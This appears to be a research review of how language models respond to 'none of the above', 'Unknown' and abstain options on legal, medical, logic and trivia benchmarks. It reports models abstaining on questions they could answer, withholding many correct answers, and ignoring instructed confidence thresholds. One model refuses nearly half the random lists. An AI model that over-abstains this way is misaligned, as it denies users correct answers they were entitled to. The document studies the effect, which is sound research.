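In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models on CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case and asks which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage attributes to that case. Demir added a sixth option saying that none of the listed holdings was correct, and made this option the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

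| Model | Type | Picks a holding when the right one is missing | Picks "none" when the right one is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% |

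Four other language models fell between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o mini, picking a wrong holding 62% to 81% of the time. Jev made this error least often, but it also answered "none" on a quarter of the questions where the right holding was listed. For a lawyer, a wrong holding is worse than a needless "none", which only means spending time looking something up, because a wrong citation can end up in a court filing and lead to sanctions.

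Demir's models did far worse on CaseHOLD than Afrasyab's did on MedQA, and one likely reason is the task. The wrong holdings in CaseHOLD are real holdings chosen for their similar wording, and a reader has to infer from the passage which one the court had in mind. Demir also ran the language models at low reasoning settings and did not tell them in the prompt how often the right holding would be missing.

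### Confidence when every option is wrong

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models, Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists that contained no correct choice, both with and without a catch-all. The lists came from three datasets. In MetaTool, the model chooses the software tool that a request calls for. In HotpotQA, it chooses the passages that support the answer to a question. In ECtHR, it reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and chooses the articles of the human rights convention that the state violated. Munot filled some lists with random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, and others with the wrong choices that originally came with the question.

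| List | Mean confidence without a catch-all | Share choosing the catch-all when offered |
|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random tools | 0.74–0.79 | 93–98% |
| HotpotQA, random passages | 0.49–0.71 | 100% |
| HotpotQA, original wrong passages | 0.61–0.67 | 79–88% |
| ECtHR, original articles | 0.83–0.87 | 7–37% |

Confidence here is the highest probability the model returned, and the ranges cover the three models. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer almost half of the random lists, so its averages include only the lists it answered.

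Without a catch-all, a model has to choose one of the listed tools, so its confidence in a tool is conditional on the right tool being on the list. High confidence in an irrelevant tool can therefore be reasonable, such as Jev's average of 78% on the random MetaTool lists. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to the list containing the right tool, and 3.9% to a particular tool being the right one. Its confidence in that tool should be 0.039 / 0.05, or 78%. If the list gains a catch-all, the model should give it 95% and the tool 3.9%. Jev's behavior was broadly consistent with this, since it chose the catch-all on 95% of the random MetaTool lists when it could.

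A model's forced-choice confidence is conditional on one of the listed tools being right. When none is right, the 0.78 can't be scored, so these lists can't show whether forced-choice confidence is calibrated. The results do show that high confidence is not evidence that a list contains a right answer. A program that accepts any choice above 0.70 would regularly call an irrelevant tool.

The ECtHR results are the most concerning, because the models usually didn't choose the catch-all even when it was available. Jev chose it in 37% of these cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and d1 in 7%. The task is also harder than spotting an irrelevant tool. The model has to determine from the facts that the state violated none of the ten listed articles, and 847 of the dataset's 1,000 cases involve at least one violation. Predicting a violation is therefore reasonable for a model that has learned how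 often the court finds one.

### Why models miss the option

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model misses "none of the above." The model may not know the correct answer. It may know the answer but fail to reject the listed ones, perhaps settling for the least incorrect. Or it may judge every listed answer to be wrong and still avoid an option worded as "none of the above."

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can look only at questions the model answered correctly in their original form. On those questions, Jev-1.14 chose the catch-all 71.0% of the time in the test by Du and colleagues, compared with 70.1% for D3-27B and 54.8% for Baichuan-M3-235B. These figures are averages that weight four datasets equally, even where the model originally got few answers right. Other figures from the same test suggest a milder failure. Between the two versions of the questions,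 16.0% of Jev-1.14's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and accuracy fell by 11.4 points, so about 13.7% must have gone from right to wrong and 2.3% from wrong to right. Of the 77.7% that were right at first, about 82% stayed right.

So, depending on the weighting, Jev failed on 18% to 29% of the questions it had answered correctly. Lucky guesses explain some of this. For example, if a model knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, it scores 77.5%, and about a tenth of its correct answers are guesses. Jev's failure rate is higher than that, so it probably did know the answers to a sizable share of the questions it failed.

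If accuracy changes when only the wording of the catch-all option changes, the model may be avoiding the option itself. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports such a test with GPT-3.5 on 300 school mathematics problems. With five options, the model got 85% right when the last option was "none of the above" and was never the answer. When it was always the answer, accuracy fell to 32%. Changing the wording to "something else" lowered accuracy further, to 17%, with the same problems and other options. With eleven options, accuracy was about 12% with either wording.

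Tam and colleagues found a similar effect on MMLU. Llama 3 8B was right 32% of the time with "none of the above" but 13% with "answer not found". For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 48% and 38%. Differences in meaning may explain part of the effect, since "answer not found" could be read as an error message and "something else" is vague. Still, a model that had firmly rejected every other option should have chosen the remaining one under any of these wordings.

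A model can also avoid "none" even when its probabilities help identify the questions where that answer is right. Demir measured how well each decision model's probability for "none" separated questions with no correct holding among the options from questions with one. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random question without a correct holding gets a higher probability for "none" than a random question with one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pplx-decider had the highest AUROC, 0.89, but chose "none" on only 44% of the questions where it was right. Jev chose it on 70% of those questions, although its AUROC was lower, at 0.78.

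A user can correct for this by accepting "none" at a lower probability. With a threshold at which pplx-decider wrongly rejects 4.2% of the lists that contain the right holding, instead of 1.8%, it correctly rejects 58% of the lists that don't. Users can't make this adjustment with ordinary language models that return only a letter.

Training can also change how often a model chooses "none of the above". Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions with and without the option. The more effective method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of right and wrong responses. It raised accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. They noticed that the model had avoided the option before training, which left it only three answers to choose from and so helped when the option was wrong. On these figures, the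 training raises overall accuracy only if the right answer is missing from more than about 24% of questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in the training, accuracy similarly rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when "none of the above" was right and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was wrong.

Some models choose "none" too often before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B chose it on 58% of Demir's questions that included the right holding. Training on correct answers reduced this to 7%, raised the model's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.89, and lowered its ECE from 0.504 to 0.023. But it also increased how often the model picked a wrong holding when the right one was missing, from 22% to 38% of those questions.

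So even a well-calibrated model can often miss "none of the above" when it is the right answer. If the model gives one holding a probability of 0.45 and "none" 0.40, it should pick the holding when all errors are equally bad, even though "none" will be right in 40% of such cases. A high rate of wrong picks therefore doesn't by itself show that a model gives the option too little probability. Showing that requires a calibration curve for the option itself, like the one Kadavath and colleagues plotted for option D.

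## What does an extra option do when the right answer is still listed?

An extra option can lower accuracy even when the right answer is still on the list, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the task. When researchers added "Unknown" to true/false logic questions, three models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every question had a definite answer. Their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. In the study by Tam and colleagues, models lost 6 points when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer.

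### "Unknown" on true/false questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this effect "abstention inflation". They took 500 questions from each of two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each question gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the facts make the hypothesis true or false. FLD contains artificial puzzles whose proofs take up to 20 steps. FOLIO's questions, which people wrote in ordinary language, have shorter proofs. Half the hypotheses were true and half false. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

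| Model and dataset | Accuracy, true/false only | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy when choosing true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
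| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

GPT-5.4-nano on FLD is the extreme case. It chose "Unknown" on more questions than it had answered correctly without the option.

The models were more accurate on the questions they still answered (last column, calculated from the two before it), so they did not choose "Unknown" at random. Over all six rows, right answers fell from about 79% to 60% of questions, and wrong answers fell from about 21% to 6%. If a right answer earns 1 point and "Unknown" earns 0, the extra option improves the total score when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 points. The prompt did not mention any penalty for wrong answers.

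Ling and colleagues also added "E. Unknown" to 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), MedQA, MMLU and LogiQA (logical reasoning from Chinese civil service exams). The models chose it on 0.2% to 7.4% of questions. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast with FOLIO. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% of the LogiQA questions right without the option, and chose "Unknown" on 5.6% of them when it was added. It got 84.2% right on FOLIO, yet chose "Unknown" four times as often there.

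The exact rates may not hold for the public models with the same names. Ling and colleagues say that a partner company ran the models on its own servers, and that these versions perform very differently from the public ones.

### What "Unknown" means in a logic question

Ling and colleagues attribute the effect to the extra option, but they also changed the question in the FLD and FOLIO prompts. The original FLD prompt asked whether the hypothesis was true or false, while the new one asked whether it was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts". The FOLIO prompt changed in a similar way. They changed the four-option prompts only by adding a fifth option.

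The new wording makes "Unknown" a reasonable answer. Both datasets also contain hypotheses whose correct label is "Unknown". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which rechecked FOLIO's labels, defines "Unknown" to mean that the hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from the premises. This makes it a catch-all option, so a model that chooses it for a provable hypothesis has made a logical mistake rather than declined to answer.

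Ling and colleagues left these undecidable hypotheses out of the main test without telling the models. With only two options, a model can infer that a proof or a disproof exists and keep looking for it. With three options, failing to find one is evidence for "Unknown". Suppose a third of hypotheses are undecidable, and a model finds the proof or disproof for 60% of the others. If it finds neither, the probability that the hypothesis is undecidable is

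$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.40} = 0.56.$$

"True" and "false" get 0.22 each, so "Unknown" is the best answer. On a test with no undecidable hypotheses, this model would choose "Unknown" for 40% of the questions and get all of those wrong, even though each choice was reasonable given the information available.

Ling and colleagues also gave the models 600 questions whose correct label was "Unknown", and the models chose it 85.1% of the time. Across these and the 1,000 main questions, the models got about 69% right with "Unknown" as a third option. Without it, they would have got only about 50% right, because the 600 questions would have had no correct answer to choose.

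Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* corrected 8.4% of FOLIO's labels, though not all the corrections would change "true" or "false" to "Unknown". The models chose "Unknown" on 15% to 22% of the FOLIO questions, so wrong labels could explain a noticeable share of those answers, but not the much higher rates on FLD, where a program generated the questions.

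Models can overuse "Unknown" on the full FOLIO dataset too. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Unknown" on 75.5% of 204 questions when the prompt did not let it reason in writing. A decoding method designed to make its answers consistent cut that rate by 16.7 points and raised accuracy by 6.8 points, so at least some of the "Unknown" answers were avoidable. According to the paper, this result reflects the restrictive prompt and not the best the model can do.

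### Synonyms and random words

Ling and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the option from that of its wording. Replacing the words "True", "False" and "Unknown" with the letters A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference.

They then replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", two words unrelated to the questions. The models chose these almost as often. They chose "Triangular" for more than 30% of answers on FLD and 14% to 21% on FOLIO. The largest change from the rate for "Unknown" was 6.2 points. "Cerulean" was a slightly weaker substitute, with a significantly lower rate for two of the six model-dataset pairs after correction for multiple tests.

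These results show that the effect does not depend on the word "Unknown", but the option's meaning may still matter. The prompt still asked whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined", then listed the permitted answers as "True", "False" and "Cerulean". A reader would naturally take "Cerulean" to mean "undetermined", and one model wrote that it would use the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

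The same inference may explain why "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" had similar effects. When the question itself includes "undetermined" as a possibility, either phrase can mean the same thing.

### How many answers did the models know?

Ling and colleagues checked whether the models could have answered the questions they marked "Unknown" by asking them again with only "True" and "False" as options. The models got 66.1% right, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the models had abstained on questions they could answer.

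A score of 66% on a two-option test requires less knowledge than it suggests. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.661,$$

so $k = 2 \times 0.661 - 1$, or about 0.32. It knows 32% of the answers and gets another 34% right by luck. Ling and colleagues do this calculation in an appendix and describe 32% as a lower bound on the share of abstentions that were unnecessary. On that account, up to two-thirds of the abstentions could reflect real ignorance.

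Even 32% isn't a firm lower bound, because knowledge can be partial. A model with calibrated confidence of 66% in every answer would also get 66% right, without being certain of any. It would do better to abstain on all of these questions if a wrong answer lost more than about 2 points.

Accuracy on the rerun also varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six pairs of model and dataset, which corresponds to knowing between 5% and 67% of the answers. The lowest figure is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which accounts for a third of all the abstentions. The model did no better than chance when it had to answer the questions it had abstained on, so the largest drop in accuracy occurred where the model had the best reason to abstain. Ling and colleagues instead call this pair the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained so often.

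The rerun may also exaggerate what the models knew the first time. It gave them a second attempt through a follow-up message in the same conversation, which included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the answer "can be reasoned out". The models therefore also learned that a proof or disproof existed. The original results suggest a lower figure. Adding the option lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and the models abstained on 34.5% of questions. If their other answers stayed the same, they had originally got about 58% of the questions they then abstained on right, which corresponds to knowing only 15% of them and guessing the rest.

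The models abstained consistently. When Ling and colleagues repeated the questions three times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of the questions (the rerun's accuracy was also 66.1%, by coincidence). If each answer had been drawn independently at the average abstention rates, the figure would have been 8.2%. This rules out random noise, but a model may also abstain consistently because it fails to find the proof every time.

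When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models answered in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the question was objectively unanswerable, not that it had been too hard for them. Ling and colleagues see this as a failure of introspection, since the models often found the answer on the rerun. But a model that used "Unknown" to mean "the facts don't settle this" would give the same explanation. That explanation may accurately describe why the model chose the option, even though the question was answerable.

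### Do the models find the answer and then discard it?

Ling and colleagues propose that the model works out the right answer and then replaces it with "Unknown" at the last moment. To test this, they used a smaller language model, DeBERTa, to judge whether each piece of written reasoning supported the hypothesis in the question, contradicted it or did neither. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy on the questions by about 20 points, but it raised the share of texts in which DeBERTa failed to find the correct label only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

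The evidence is much weaker for the questions on which the models abstained. DeBERTa found the correct label in 40.6% of those texts and the opposite label in 37.4%, which is statistically no different from an even split. Only 22.1% appeared to support neither label. That share may be too low, because DeBERTa processed long texts in pieces and the piece that leaned most strongly one way determined the result. If a model considered a proof and then rejected it, its text could be classified as accepting the proof. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the texts alone don't establish their explanation and rely on the rerun instead.

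One of Ling and colleagues' own examples shows the difficulty. The facts are that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which the dataset labels false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be a human and not a phone, concluded that the facts did not prove the hypothesis, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say this reasoning had already reached "false", but it showed only that the hypothesis might be false, which supports "Uncertain". To reach "false", the model still had to establish that Jack is human and that the facts rule out being both a human and a phone.

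In another example, GPT-5.4-nano had to prove that "Kendra is presidential". Without the extra option, it linked five facts into a complete proof. With "Unknown" available, it noted that no fact directly stated a step it needed, and stopped without trying to derive that step. The option seems to have made the model stop searching sooner, so the error began during its reasoning, well before it gave an answer.

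Ling and colleagues also examined the open model Olmo-3-7B with the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final output step to each layer's intermediate result, which shows how likely each word would be if the computation stopped there. Adding the option made "Unknown" much more likely relative to the other two answers, but only in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, the logarithm of its relative probability rose by 11.7 in the version trained to follow instructions, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in a version trained only with reinforcement learning.

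Much of this rise would occur in any model that follows instructions. One prompt didn't include "Unknown", while the other listed it as a permitted answer, with an instruction to choose it if the facts were insufficient. The probe locates the layers where that instruction affects the output. It didn't test whether earlier layers contained the correct answer; Ling and colleagues say they inferred that indirectly.

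### Training, size and difficulty

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from Google's Gemma 4 models, which Ling and colleagues tested at four sizes. At the two smallest sizes, the instruction-tuned versions were more accurate than the base models but also chose "Unknown" more often. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 more points of abstention. At the two largest sizes, the tuned models were still more accurate, and the difference in abstention nearly disappeared.

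Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards "Unknown" in the same way whether a problem has no answer or is too hard for the model, so the model learns to choose it whenever a problem is difficult. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because larger base models abstained more often than smaller ones. Larger models may learn from ordinary text that "unknown" is a normal answer to this type of question.

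Some fine-tuning data teaches the same thing directly. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) includes examples from FOLIO and ProofWriter, another logic dataset, that list "Uncertain" or "Unknown" as a regular third answer. It is not known whether the models Ling and colleagues tested had trained on such examples.

Abstention also increased with proof length (rank correlation 0.32), but it could exceed 20% even on proofs of one to three steps. Other settings had less effect. Moving "Unknown" to another position changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and raising the temperature from 0 to 2 changed it by at most 7.4 points.

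### An abstain option on medical questions

Du and colleagues ran a similar test in their medical study, but with an option called "ABSTAIN". They added it to 2,501 questions on clinical judgment from six datasets and kept the right answer in place. The averages in the table count each dataset equally.

| Model | Abstained | Original accuracy, all questions | Original accuracy, questions still answered | Accuracy on those questions with "ABSTAIN" listed |
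|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13 | 4.5% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Jev-1.14 | 4.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| D3-27B | 2.9% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 78.9% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 0.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| Kev-4B | 23.9% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.3% | 65.7% | 70.5% | 71.4% |

The extra option barely raised Jev's accuracy, by 0.3 points for Jev-1.13 and 0.5 for Jev-1.14. The questions Jev still answered were slightly easier than average, which alone would have raised its accuracy by about 0.6 points, but it did slightly worse on those questions than it had without the option.

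Jev abstained almost entirely on the two datasets where it was most accurate. Jev-1.13 withheld an answer on 260 of the 2,501 questions, or 10.4%, more than twice the average rate in the table. These figures can both be correct only if at least 256 of the abstentions came from the two largest datasets, which have 1,000 questions each. In one, the model picks the diagnosis code that fits a hospital note, and in the other, it identifies which of four abdominal diseases a patient has. Jev's original accuracies on these datasets were 94.6% and 95.5%. It abstained on at most four questions in the other four datasets combined, including MedXpertQA, a difficult exam on which it got 33.1% right. Jev-1.14 followed the same pattern.

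Jev's abstentions could therefore help little, because even perfect accuracy on those two datasets would have raised the six-dataset average by less than 2 points. The published averages imply that Jev-1.13 had originally answered correctly on roughly 85% of the questions it abstained on. That error rate of roughly 15% is higher than its usual 5% on these datasets, so the abstentions carried some information about likely mistakes. But Jev withheld about five or six right answers for each wrong one, and abstaining removed almost none of its many errors on MedXpertQA.

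Other models' abstention rates on the same questions ranged from 0.8% to 59.9%. The weakest models did not always abstain the most. MedGemma-4B-IT got only 56.3% of the questions right and almost never abstained, while the more accurate Kimi-K2.6 abstained 41.3% of the time.

Models may fail to abstain even when a question lacks essential information. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key details from medical exam questions and added an abstain option. In a sample that people reviewed, models abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where they should have. The reviewers agreed with 71.43% of the abstentions, but they thought abstention was appropriate in 77.55% of all cases, so abstaining at random would have done about as well on this measure. The percentages match a sample of 49 cases with seven abstentions, five of them justified, so the 71.43% figure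 is very uncertain.

### Why the same option is overused in one task and ignored in another

The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. In the logic tests, the question included "undetermined" as a possibility. On an exam question about the best treatment for a patient, "Unknown" and "ABSTAIN" don't name a treatment. A model that looks for the best answer therefore has a reason to consider "undetermined" in the logic tests and to pass over "Unknown" or "ABSTAIN" on the exam.

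The tasks also differ in what a model can infer from failing. A model that can't find a proof can take that as a sign that no proof exists, but not knowing which drug is best isn't evidence about whether a best drug exists. Exam questions almost always have a right answer, so a model trained on them has little reason to expect an exception. Consistent with this, Jev abstained on questions from hospital records, which can be incomplete, but almost never on exam questions, even hard ones.

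The models tested by Ling and colleagues abstained more often on the true/false exam than on the four-option exam. A model that didn't know the answers and weighed the risks carefully would do the opposite, because a blind guess is right half the time on a true/false question but only a quarter of the time with four options.

These explanations remain untested because the logic and exam prompts differed in several ways at once. Researchers could add "Cerulean" to the logic questions while still asking only whether the hypothesis is true or false. If models kept choosing it about as often, that would support the view that any extra option triggers abstention. Researchers could also keep "Unknown" but tell the models that every hypothesis is provable or refutable. If abstentions then nearly disappeared, most of the earlier ones were probably mistaken claims about the facts rather than refusals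 to answer.

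## Does choosing to abstain reflect low confidence?

Abstaining partly reflects low confidence. Models abstain more often when their confidence is low, and researchers can change how often a model abstains by altering its internal activations. But the abstention rate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and sometimes hardly changes with the stated reward for abstaining. In one test, adding a line that named "I abstain" as a permitted reply raised the average rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90% left the rate almost unchanged.

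### Confidence measured before the option appears

When a list includes an abstain option, the model's probabilities reflect its decision whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) therefore measured confidence before offering the option to abstain. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four options, and the model had to choose one. For example, one question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option, calibrated with a temperature fitted to another 1,000 questions.

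They then asked the same questions with a fifth option that let the model avoid answering.

| Model | Forced-choice accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Confidence at which abstaining and answering are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

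The fourth column is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues give slightly higher figures for Qwen and Gemma. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

Accuracy rose only modestly because the models abstained on many questions they had originally answered correctly. If their other answers stayed the same, GPT-4o had been right on about 60% of the questions it abstained on, and DeepSeek on about 66%.

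To find out what predicted abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

$C$ is the forced-choice confidence, and $D$ is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. Abstaining and answering are equally likely when the sum in the exponent is zero, which gives

$$C = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}.$$

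For Qwen, $\beta_0$ is 3.017, $\beta_C$ is −4.510 and $\beta_D$ is 0.041. At the average $D$ of 0.646, the balance point is 3.043 / 4.510, or about 0.675. Abstention falls gradually as confidence rises, from about 69% at a confidence of 0.50 to 27% at 0.90.

GPT-4o's balance point is less certain than the table suggests. The reported 77% comes from a regression that includes both confidence and difficulty. The regression on confidence alone has coefficients of 2.746 and −4.871, which put the balance point at 56%. Difficulty had so little effect that including it shouldn't move the balance point by 21 percentage points.

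An increase of 0.1 in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search found relevant text. Even so, confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. A statistical model using confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate and 1 means predicting perfectly.

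Confidence also predicted accuracy imperfectly. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the four models (0.5 is chance). A model that abstains when its confidence is low can therefore still withhold many right answers.

### A fifth option with two meanings

The second-round prompt added option 5 and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. It also warned that some questions might have no correct answer on the list and said, "It's better to be safe than sorry." In fact, every question had a correct answer on the list. Choosing 5 could mean declining to answer, as with an abstain option, or indicating that the correct answer was not listed, as with a catch-all.

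The warning also changes what the confidence figures mean, because forced-choice confidence is calculated as if the right answer is always listed. If the warning led GPT-4o to answer as if 30% of the lists were incomplete, a forced-choice confidence of 77% would correspond to a 54% chance of being right (0.77 × 0.70), so the threshold could be much less demanding than it looks.

Adding the option to abstain also changed the models' preferences among the four real answers. Kumaran and colleagues renormalized the probabilities over those four and compared them with the forced choice. DeepSeek's top answer stayed the same on 92% of the questions it answered, but on only 67% of those where it abstained. For Qwen, the figures were 90% and 77%. A warning that some lists are incomplete gives no reason to prefer one listed answer to another, so these changes are option-set dependence. Some of them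 may occur because the top answers had similar probabilities. Models abstained more when no option stood out, and such answers easily swap places after any change to the prompt.

### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have a common cause, such as an unfamiliar topic. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's intermediate activations while it processes a prompt. They used Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to the model's internals. To get these numbers, they took 25 correctly answered questions where the best answer led the abstain option by a lot and 25 where it led by a little, then subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's. Adding the result should make the model act more confident, and subtracting it should make the model act less confident.

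On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. Steering toward high confidence made the model more willing to answer but gave it no new knowledge, and the additional answers were right only about half the time.

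The experiment shows these activations affect abstention, but it doesn't isolate confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted the questions partly by the probability of the abstain option itself, so the direction they found may represent "answer rather than abstain". Their breakdown of the effect doesn't isolate confidence either. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to abstention. But Gemma always picked its most likely option, so moving probability away from the abstain option is almost the same as abstaining less.

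A later experiment on Gemma 4 31B avoids much of this problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) took steering directions from activations recorded just after the model's forced-choice answer, before any mention of abstaining. One direction separated answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other separated answers with high and low token probabilities. Kumaran removed the part of each direction that overlapped with the other. Steering toward low stated confidence still raised abstention, and steering with the token-probability direction also had an effect. Steering toward high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained.

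### Following an instructed threshold

In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues set a confidence threshold for answering. The prompt asked the model to estimate privately the chance that its answer was right, give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5 to consult an all-knowing model. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

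A model that follows the instruction switches from answering to abstaining when the threshold reaches its confidence. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it switched much too early. The fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T = -97.6 + 1.80\,C,$$

with both $T$ and $C$ in percent. A compliant model would have $T = C$. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o's switching point was 46%. At a confidence of 54%, it was close to zero, so the model abstained about half the time even when the instructions gave it no reason to. In a four-option question, the most likely option always has a probability of at least 25%, so a threshold of 10% should never lead to abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at that threshold.

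Other models deviated differently. At 80% confidence, Qwen's switching point was 67%. Kumaran and colleagues give 76% for DeepSeek and call it essentially well calibrated, but that figure applies to questions GPT-4o never got right in 20 runs. For questions of average difficulty, the published coefficients imply a switching point of around 95%, which would make DeepSeek too willing to answer.

The first version of the instructions had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase that reached 100% abstention for the main experiment, so the results show what Gemma can do with a favorable prompt rather than how it usually responds to a threshold.

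### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Confidence stated in words predicted abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probabilities, although it was a worse guide than those probabilities to which answers were right. To investigate why, Kumaran ran a second study in which a model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate prompt. In a third prompt, it saw its answer again and either committed to it or abstained, in which case the user would get "I don't know". Abstaining was therefore a separate decision about one answer rather than one of the listed answer options.

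The table gives the AUROC of three confidence measures for GPT-4o on 2,000 SimpleQA questions.

| Confidence measure | Predicting whether the answer is right | Predicting whether the model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as one of ten phrases | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Stated as a number from 0 to 100 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Token probability, calibrated | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later abstain much better than it predicted whether the model's answer was correct. The study covered eight models, four of which reasoned in writing, and up to four benchmarks. Across all combinations, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for abstention than for correctness. For token probabilities in the models that answered without reasoning, the average difference was only 0.015, although it was 0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

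Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. A simpler explanation is that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when that estimate is low. Confidence would then predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, because the decision to abstain depends directly on the estimate.

To separate these explanations, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. For the ten-phrase ratings, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that leftover noise would have predicted neither. But if the model abstains when its noisy estimate is low, the noise should predict abstention too. The test shows that stated confidence contains something related to abstention but not to correctness. It can't show whether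 that is a readiness to commit or a persistent error in the estimate.

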